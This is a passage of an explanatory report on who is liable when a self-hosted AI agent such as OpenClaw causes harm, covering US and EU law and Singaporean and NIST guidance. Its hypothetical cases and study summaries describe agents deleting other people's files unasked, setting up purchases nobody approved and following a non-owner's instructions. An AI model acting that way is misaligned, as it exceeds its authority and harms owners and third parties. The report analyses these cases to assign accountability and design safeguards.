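- **The framework's developers** could blame the owner for giving the agent too much access. The housemate could point to the default settings and to the missing approval step for scheduled jobs.
- **The skill's author** recommended deleting old files without first checking who owned them or whether a copy existed. That looks careless if the author expected agents to follow the advice unsupervised. It is unclear whether writing a skill counts as developing or modifying AI under AB 316, but ordinary negligence law applies either way.
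- **The model provider** is the furthest from the loss. It could say that it didn't know what tools the model had or whose files were on the disk. The housemate would need evidence that the provider knew its model tended to delete things without asking and did too little about it.

A court can also take the housemate's own carelessness into account. If it valued his loss at $2,000 and found him 20% at fault for keeping the only copy on someone else's server, he could recover at most $1,600.

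Open-source licenses usually disclaim liability, and a model provider's terms may limit it. The housemate didn't agree to any of these terms, so they probably wouldn't defeat his claim. The owner did, which makes it harder for her to sue in her own right. Under the EU Directive, such terms couldn't limit an injured person's claim, even the owner's.

### Who pays for the coffee

In the EU, the Directive gives the owner no claim for the coffee, even if the assistant was defective. National contract law determines whether the orders bind her, and consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. Since a box arrives every two weeks, this right would cover only one box, or perhaps two.

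American law has had specific rules on purchases by software for more than 25 years. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Federal law on electronic signatures and the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, also apply. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. In Maine's version, *§9414. Automated transaction* provides that two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

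The owner therefore can't cancel the orders merely because she had forgotten the job. The act treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and the intention to make a contract comes from how that person programmed and used it, so the coffee shop doesn't need to prove that she was thinking about coffee in November.

She might argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that chose to create the schedule. The act's drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might one day learn from experience and alter their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Her argument is weak here because she asked for a regular supply and gave the agent a way to pay. It would be stronger if she had asked only about coffee prices and the agent had set up a subscription.

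The act also has rules on errors, but they don't fit a forgotten schedule. West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits a record to the other. It gives a buyer two ways out:

1. The buyer and seller agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. The buyer followed it and the seller didn't, although following it would have revealed the error.
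2. A human buyer made a mistake while dealing with the seller's program, and the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The buyer must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have received no benefit from them.

Each coffee order reached the shop exactly as the job specified, so there was no transmission error. The rule on human mistakes wouldn't help the owner either, because her program placed the orders. That rule would help her if she herself had typed 100 instead of 10 on the shop's website and the site had offered no confirmation page.

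If the agent had ordered 100 boxes when the job specified 10, she could avoid the order provided that she and the shop had agreed to require a confirmation code for large orders and the shop hadn't asked for one. Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake would apply, and she would have a better chance if the shop had reason to realize that an order of 100 boxes of coffee for a cabin was a mistake.

The rule on human mistakes can also work against an owner. When her agent sells used books, for example, a customer who orders the wrong one may be able to cancel if the agent offered no chance to check the order. A seller's agent should therefore repeat the order and wait for confirmation before completing a sale.

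The owner could try to recover the $630 from the parties behind the software. The shopping skill's author could have required an end date, and the framework's developers could have made the scheduler ask her every few months whether to continue. The model provider only supplied a model that interpreted her request correctly. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and she would have to explain why she missed seven months of charges. AB 316 would stop these defendants from blaming the agent's autonomy, but she would still have no good evidence that they were negligent, so she will probably have to pay for the coffee.

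### Who suffers when there is no record

The housemate needs a record to connect the deletion to a particular defect. Without one, he can show that his photographs are gone, but not whether the skill's advice, the model's interpretation, a default setting or the owner's own instruction caused the loss, so each defendant can blame the others.

Under the Directive, once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. But this covers only evidence the defendant has. The framework's developers may have design documents and test results, while the job's definition and the agent's session logs are on the owner's server. The model provider may have kept some of the requests it received. The developers could therefore comply fully with a disclosure order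 without revealing who or what created the job.

Germany has partly solved this problem. Its courts can also order third parties to disclose evidence, as A&O Shearman explains. The firm's examples are authorities, suppliers, and software and service providers, but the housemate suing the developers could try to obtain the owner's logs this way. The owner could refuse on the same grounds that allow a witness not to testify. If she did, the court could not presume a defect in the developers' product.

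A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The housemate wouldn't have to explain how the model works, but he would still need some evidence of what probably happened, which is harder to supply without a record. Under the Directive, a court must also presume a defect if a product lacks legally required logging, but this helps only if some law requires an assistant of this kind to keep logs.

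When the housemate sues the owner for carelessness, he has to prove his case, so a missing record can help her at first. But he can easily show that the server was hers and that her assistant deleted the files. She needs evidence that she asked only for more disk space, that the agent added the deletion job by itself, or that the skill recommended it. In California, she would need the same evidence to shift part of the blame to the skill's author. Without it, a court has only her word, and it may consider the lack of any record careless.

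An inaccurate record could be worse for her than none. The deletion job could appear under her name in OpenClaw's job list although she never asked for it, and she would need the conversation itself to correct that. She would have the same problem with the coffee orders if a visitor had set them up by messaging the agent. The shop could point to her account and payment card, and she would have to show that someone else had made the request.

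Under the Directive, the housemate has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But if the agent created the clean-up job in March and the job first deleted the photographs in June, the entry for its creation in OpenClaw's 30-day activity ledger would no longer be available by the day of the loss. The owner should copy the job's definition and the session logs as soon as she learns of the deletion, before she removes the job.

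## Proposals for dividing responsibility

The law may determine who pays for a loss but not who should be held responsible for a change an agent made. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed ways to divide that responsibility, mostly for businesses. Their proposals can be tested on a household example.

In January, an owner tells her assistant to "keep my server tidy". A skill she has installed suggests a weekly clean-up, so the assistant creates a job that runs the skill's script every Sunday at 3 a.m. For three months, the script deletes only temporary files more than 30 days old. In April, the skill's author releases an update with "better detection of clutter", which makes the script also delete compressed archives that nobody has opened for 90 days. The owner installs it together with eleven other updates. The next Sunday, the job deletes a running club's race results, which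 she was storing for the club as a favor. The club pays a typist $500 to enter them again from paper.

The job has the same name, time and command in OpenClaw's list before and after the update. Nobody did anything outrageous. The owner's request was vague but normal, the weekly schedule was sensible, and the author was trying to free more space.

### Whoever delegated the work

One principle is that whoever authorized the delegation is responsible for the results, which here means the owner. The club knows who she is and can go to her without seeing any logs. She also chose to let an agent work on a disk that held other people's files, and nobody else involved knew the files were there.

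It is hard to decide what she authorized. If the agent had shown her the January job, she would almost certainly have agreed to it, but she would probably have refused the April version or excluded the club's folder. The principle therefore works better for harm caused by the original job than for harm caused by the update. She did install the update, but she approved twelve at once, which is weak evidence that she agreed to what one of them did.

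She should still answer to the club, which authorized nothing at all. That doesn't mean she should bear the whole cost in the end.

### Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

One proposal is to put the cost of a loss on whoever could most easily prevent the next one. Economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose 10,000 owners use the skill. The author might have needed two hours to make the updated script list the additional files and wait for confirmation before deleting them. If every owner instead spent five minutes examining the update, the total would be about 833 hours, so on these figures the author should pay.

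Only the owner knew that some of the archives belonged to a running club, and she could have excluded that folder in a minute. Who could have avoided the mistake most easily depends on how one describes it. It was the author if the mistake was to start deleting a new kind of file without asking, and the owner if it was to run an automatic clean-up on a disk that held someone else's only digital copy.

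The framework's developers could also have stopped the April job. OpenClaw can already refuse to run an approved command if a file the command uses has changed since the approval, and the developers could have applied that rule to every scheduled script by default. But this would also have stopped jobs after thousands of harmless updates, which can cause approval fatigue.

### Whoever profits

Another argument is that people who gain from an activity should also bear its losses. A business can often insure itself or spread a loss over its customers. If the author charged 10,000 subscribers for the skill, the club's $500 would come to five cents each.

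In this example, however, the skill and the framework are free. Only the model provider earned anything, perhaps a few cents when the agent set up the job. If the job runs the script directly, the provider hasn't received a request from it since. Making the provider pay would put the cost on a company that could have done almost nothing about the update.

Counting benefits other than money doesn't help much. The owner got a tidier server, but the club also got free storage, so by that reasoning the club should bear part of its own loss. The principle is more useful for deciding who should buy insurance than who was at fault.

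### In shares

The fourth approach divides the loss among everyone who contributed. The owner and the author might each pay 40% ($200) and the framework's developers 20% ($100). This matches the common feeling that several people were partly to blame, but nothing in the example justifies setting the owner's share at 40% rather than 25% or 60%.

Dividing liability into shares can also leave the injured party without full compensation. If the author is known only by a username and can't be found, the club gets $300 of its $500. If the club can instead claim the full amount from any responsible party, it gets $500 from the owner, who then has to find the author to recover his share.

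The best arrangement for the tidy server combines two of these principles. The owner compensates the club because she delegated the work, then recovers some of the money from the skill's author because he could have prevented the harm with little effort. The second step will often fail when the skill is free, since its author may be impossible to find or may have promised nothing. The owner would then bear the full loss, which gives her a good reason to keep automatic deletion away from other people's files.

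### When everyone can blame someone else

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, written by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI before OpenClaw existed, illustrates the underlying problem with a hypothetical case. A user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, but it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money. The airline could also have insisted on a human's consent.

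Each of them could have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. The white paper also warns of the opposite injustice, holding someone responsible for a harm they could not reasonably have prevented. As a safeguard, it proposes that at least one person, company or other legal entity be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. Holding only an AI system accountable would not satisfy this requirement.

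Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on basic practices for developers, deployers and users, so that after a harm people could ask who had not followed them. Their seven headings include requiring approval, setting safe defaults, keeping the agent's activity legible and ensuring that someone can interrupt it. They leave open how to structure accountability and how much of it each party should bear.

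The white paper's division of roles doesn't fit a self-hosted assistant very well. The paper defines the deployer as whoever builds and operates the system around the model, including its instructions, tools and user interface. With OpenClaw, the framework's developers build most of that system, skill authors add parts, and the owner both operates it and uses it. The paper acknowledges that several parties can share one role but treats the division of responsibility among them as beyond its scope, although most of the dispute in the tidy server case is about that division.

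OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, since it develops models and would benefit from a rule that placed more responsibility on deployers and users. The proposals therefore deserve careful examination, but the cheesecake example doesn't favor the company, because Shavit and colleagues mention the model's developer first among the parties that could prevent the mistake.

The *Agents of Chaos* study gives the same problem a real setting. Shapira and colleagues describe accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harms as unresolved questions, and call on lawyers, policymakers and researchers from other fields to work on them. In the case of the undeleted email, there are several candidates for blame:

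- The non-owner kept asking for the deletion and twice approved the reset.
- The owner's setup had left the agent without a tool for deleting mail.
- The framework let one agent take instructions from both of them.
- The provider had trained a model that accepted the reset as a solution.

The question of blame also differs between fields. A psychologist might study whom people blame, while a philosopher asks whom they would be justified in blaming. A court has to decide on the available evidence, even if philosophers still disagree. In the tidy-server case, the club's members would probably blame the owner because she is the only person they know. A philosopher might care more about whether she could have foreseen the deletion, and a court might focus on whether anyone could prove which version of the script ran.

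The agent may not notice a doubtful case and ask. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at about level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at that level can carry out defined tasks by itself, but it takes a level 3 agent to recognize when a task exceeds its competence and hand it to a person. Newer models may do better, but in the tidy-server case the model may not be running when the script deletes the archives, so a more careful model wouldn't necessarily help.

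### What Singapore asks of organizations

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published some of the most detailed official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released the first version in January, revised it in May and updated the revision in June. Following the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

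IMDA recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It also recommends recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person, and tracking all agents and their permissions in a central system. For the tidy server, such a record would show that the agent created the job while working for the owner, but it would include the skill author's later change to what the job did only if it also covered software updates.

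IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, for a limited time or session, and not letting it pass that access on. The agent should also be unable to do anything that the person authorizing it isn't allowed to do. This last limit is useful in a company, where a clerk who can't delete another department's records can't authorize an agent to delete them. It does very little on a home server, because the owner has administrator rights and could delete the club's results herself.

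A time limit might not have saved the results either. If the permission had expired after 60 days, the agent would have asked for a renewal in March. The owner would have renewed the permission after seeing that the script deleted only temporary files, and the update would have arrived a few weeks later. IMDA's advice on managing changes would have worked better. IMDA recommends that certain events, including model updates and tool changes, trigger a review, with more thorough reviews for riskier changes.

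In organizations, people remain accountable for the agents. IMDA suggests dividing the work: leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set the protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. In one of its examples, an application for drafting reports at the accounting firm PwC Singapore, a central team monitors changes to the model and manages updates so that users don't have to. The owner of the tidy server has no such team to manage updates, and she installed twelve at once.

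### Singapore's advice for OpenClaw owners

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) also applies the framework to OpenClaw and includes advice for individuals. It recommends separate accounts for the agent, an isolated machine, and several agents with narrow tasks instead of one that can do everything. It advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. IMDA also recommends keeping the stop switch and logs where the agent can't alter them, and changing where OpenClaw saves its logs, because the default is a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

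One recommended test closely resembles the tidy server case. The owner asks the agent to "clean up the folder" and checks that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. This is a good test, but in January it would have shown the tidy server's owner a list of temporary files. To catch the April change, she would have had to repeat the test after the update, both in a chat and on the scheduled job.

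The advice on skills has a similar gap. IMDA treats a skill without recent maintenance as riskier, and recommends installing OpenClaw's own updates promptly because many of them fix security faults. Both points are reasonable, but the clean-up skill was well maintained and its latest update caused the loss. Waiting to examine each update leaves an owner exposed to known faults for longer, while installing everything immediately means accepting changes she hasn't read. She could install OpenClaw's security fixes at once and delay updates to any skill that can delete files until she has seen a preview.

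IMDA also argues that accepting the risks of a powerful agent should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked default settings. This makes the owner responsible for deciding, but it is also a good reason to ask the framework's developers to present the decision to her.

### What NIST has proposed

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started at an earlier stage. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out three areas of work:

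- technical standards led by industry, with American leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source protocols for agents
- research on agents' security and identity

The announcement says that agents should work securely on behalf of their users, but it doesn't discuss who should be accountable when they don't.

A related concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the demonstration concerns agents in businesses and is meant to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology.

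Private owners could still benefit if the resulting standards reached open-source frameworks. A common way to record which agent created a job, and on whose behalf, would make it easier to find out who caused a change.

### When one person has every role

Several of Singapore's recommendations assume that different people write the rules, approve the agent's actions and check the approvals, but a private owner does all three.

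| Recommendation | Why an organization can follow it | What a private owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Divide duties among leaders, product teams, security staff and users | They are different people | Write down the agent's limits before giving it a task |
| Audit whether people approve requests carefully | An auditor can review someone else's decisions | Have software count how many requests she refuses and how quickly she answers |
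| Review changes according to their risk | A reviewer need not be the person who wanted the change | Preview what an updated script would delete before its next run |
| Train the people who supervise agents | An employer can arrange and require it | Practice stopping the agent and restoring a file |
| Give users a human contact for complaints | Someone is on duty | Tell the running club what the agent can reach and how to contact her |

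The lack of employees matters more because the owner has no independent reviewer than because she has less help with the work. When she wrote "tidy", she was thinking of temporary files. If an approval request in April had said "delete clutter", she might have assumed it meant the same files and agreed. A colleague who hadn't written the instruction would have been more likely to ask what counted as clutter.

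Some safeguards don't need a second person. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, decides how much freedom to give an agent that handles technical support requests. The company considers how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The owner can ask the same questions. Deleting a temporary file is harmless, but the job could also delete the only digital copy of something, and nobody will be reviewing its steps at three on a Sunday morning. She might therefore have the job move files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them.

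She could also make the review more independent by asking a friend to read the list of jobs twice a year. Software can help too, if it reports changes according to fixed rules that the agent can't edit. Time can also help, since an owner who returns to an instruction after several months may read it almost as a stranger would.

### Present and future selves

In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Michael Schrage bases a system for controlling agents on this difference between a person's earlier and later selves. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-control as a contest between a person's present self and future selves with different preferences. For example, someone who hides his cigarettes in the morning is trying to stop his evening self from smoking.

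Schrage argues that an agent can obey its owner perfectly and still serve the wrong version of her, because it works for whichever version is giving instructions. He proposes a charter, in which the owner sets out the agent's authority and when it must ask her, and a commitment ledger, which records what she decided earlier. In his example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any contract renewal that costs over 5% more. At 11 p.m., he orders it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and returns it to him for a decision, rather than obeying or refusing.

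For important tasks, he adds a step he calls Reflective Escrow. The agent finishes the work but withholds the result until the person changes an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the definition of success in the request, not just its wording.

This system was designed for people who abandon good decisions when they are tired or tempted. The owner of the tidy server has almost the opposite problem. She typed her instruction in a few seconds in January, and by April she would have thought about it more carefully if anything had reminded her of it. A ledger that always protected earlier decisions would protect her careless January instruction too.

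Schrage partly avoids this problem. In his system, a charter's authority depends on how someone wrote it, including whether they deliberated and made an explicit commitment, so an instruction like "Keep my server tidy" would not qualify. He also insists that people must remain free to revise their commitments, and in his sample charter he asks the agent to distinguish deliberate revision from unexamined drift.

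The larger weakness is that his contract example depends on a new order that conflicts with an old rule. When the owner has forgotten a job, she gives no new order. The scheduler starts the script, and the agent has no conflict to report. Her reminder has to come from a date or from a change in what the job does.

Two of Schrage's ideas would help if the software applied them to standing jobs. Before creating the clean-up, the agent could have required her to define success, and she might have written "temporary files only". The system could then have measured what he calls commitment drift, the gap between the recorded plan and what happened. A script about to delete archives would have departed from her plan even though she had given no new instruction, but the check would have to run before the deletion to prevent it.

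His proposal is meant to guide decisions, not to divide blame. Telling the running club that an earlier self set up the job would be a poor excuse, because the club is still owed the same $500. The proposal helps the owner only if she records in January what she asked for, what the job may delete, and how to stop it, so that she has enough information to change course in April.

Schrage presents no experimental evidence that the system works, and he raises a serious objection to it. People may not want software that measures their different selves, and constant reflection could spoil the convenience that made them use an agent. He therefore proposes reserving the system for decisions with serious consequences. An owner who reviewed 35 standing jobs twice a year, at two minutes per review, would spend a little over two hours a year on them. She could shorten that by skipping the jobs that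 only read the weather and concentrating on those that delete, send or buy things.
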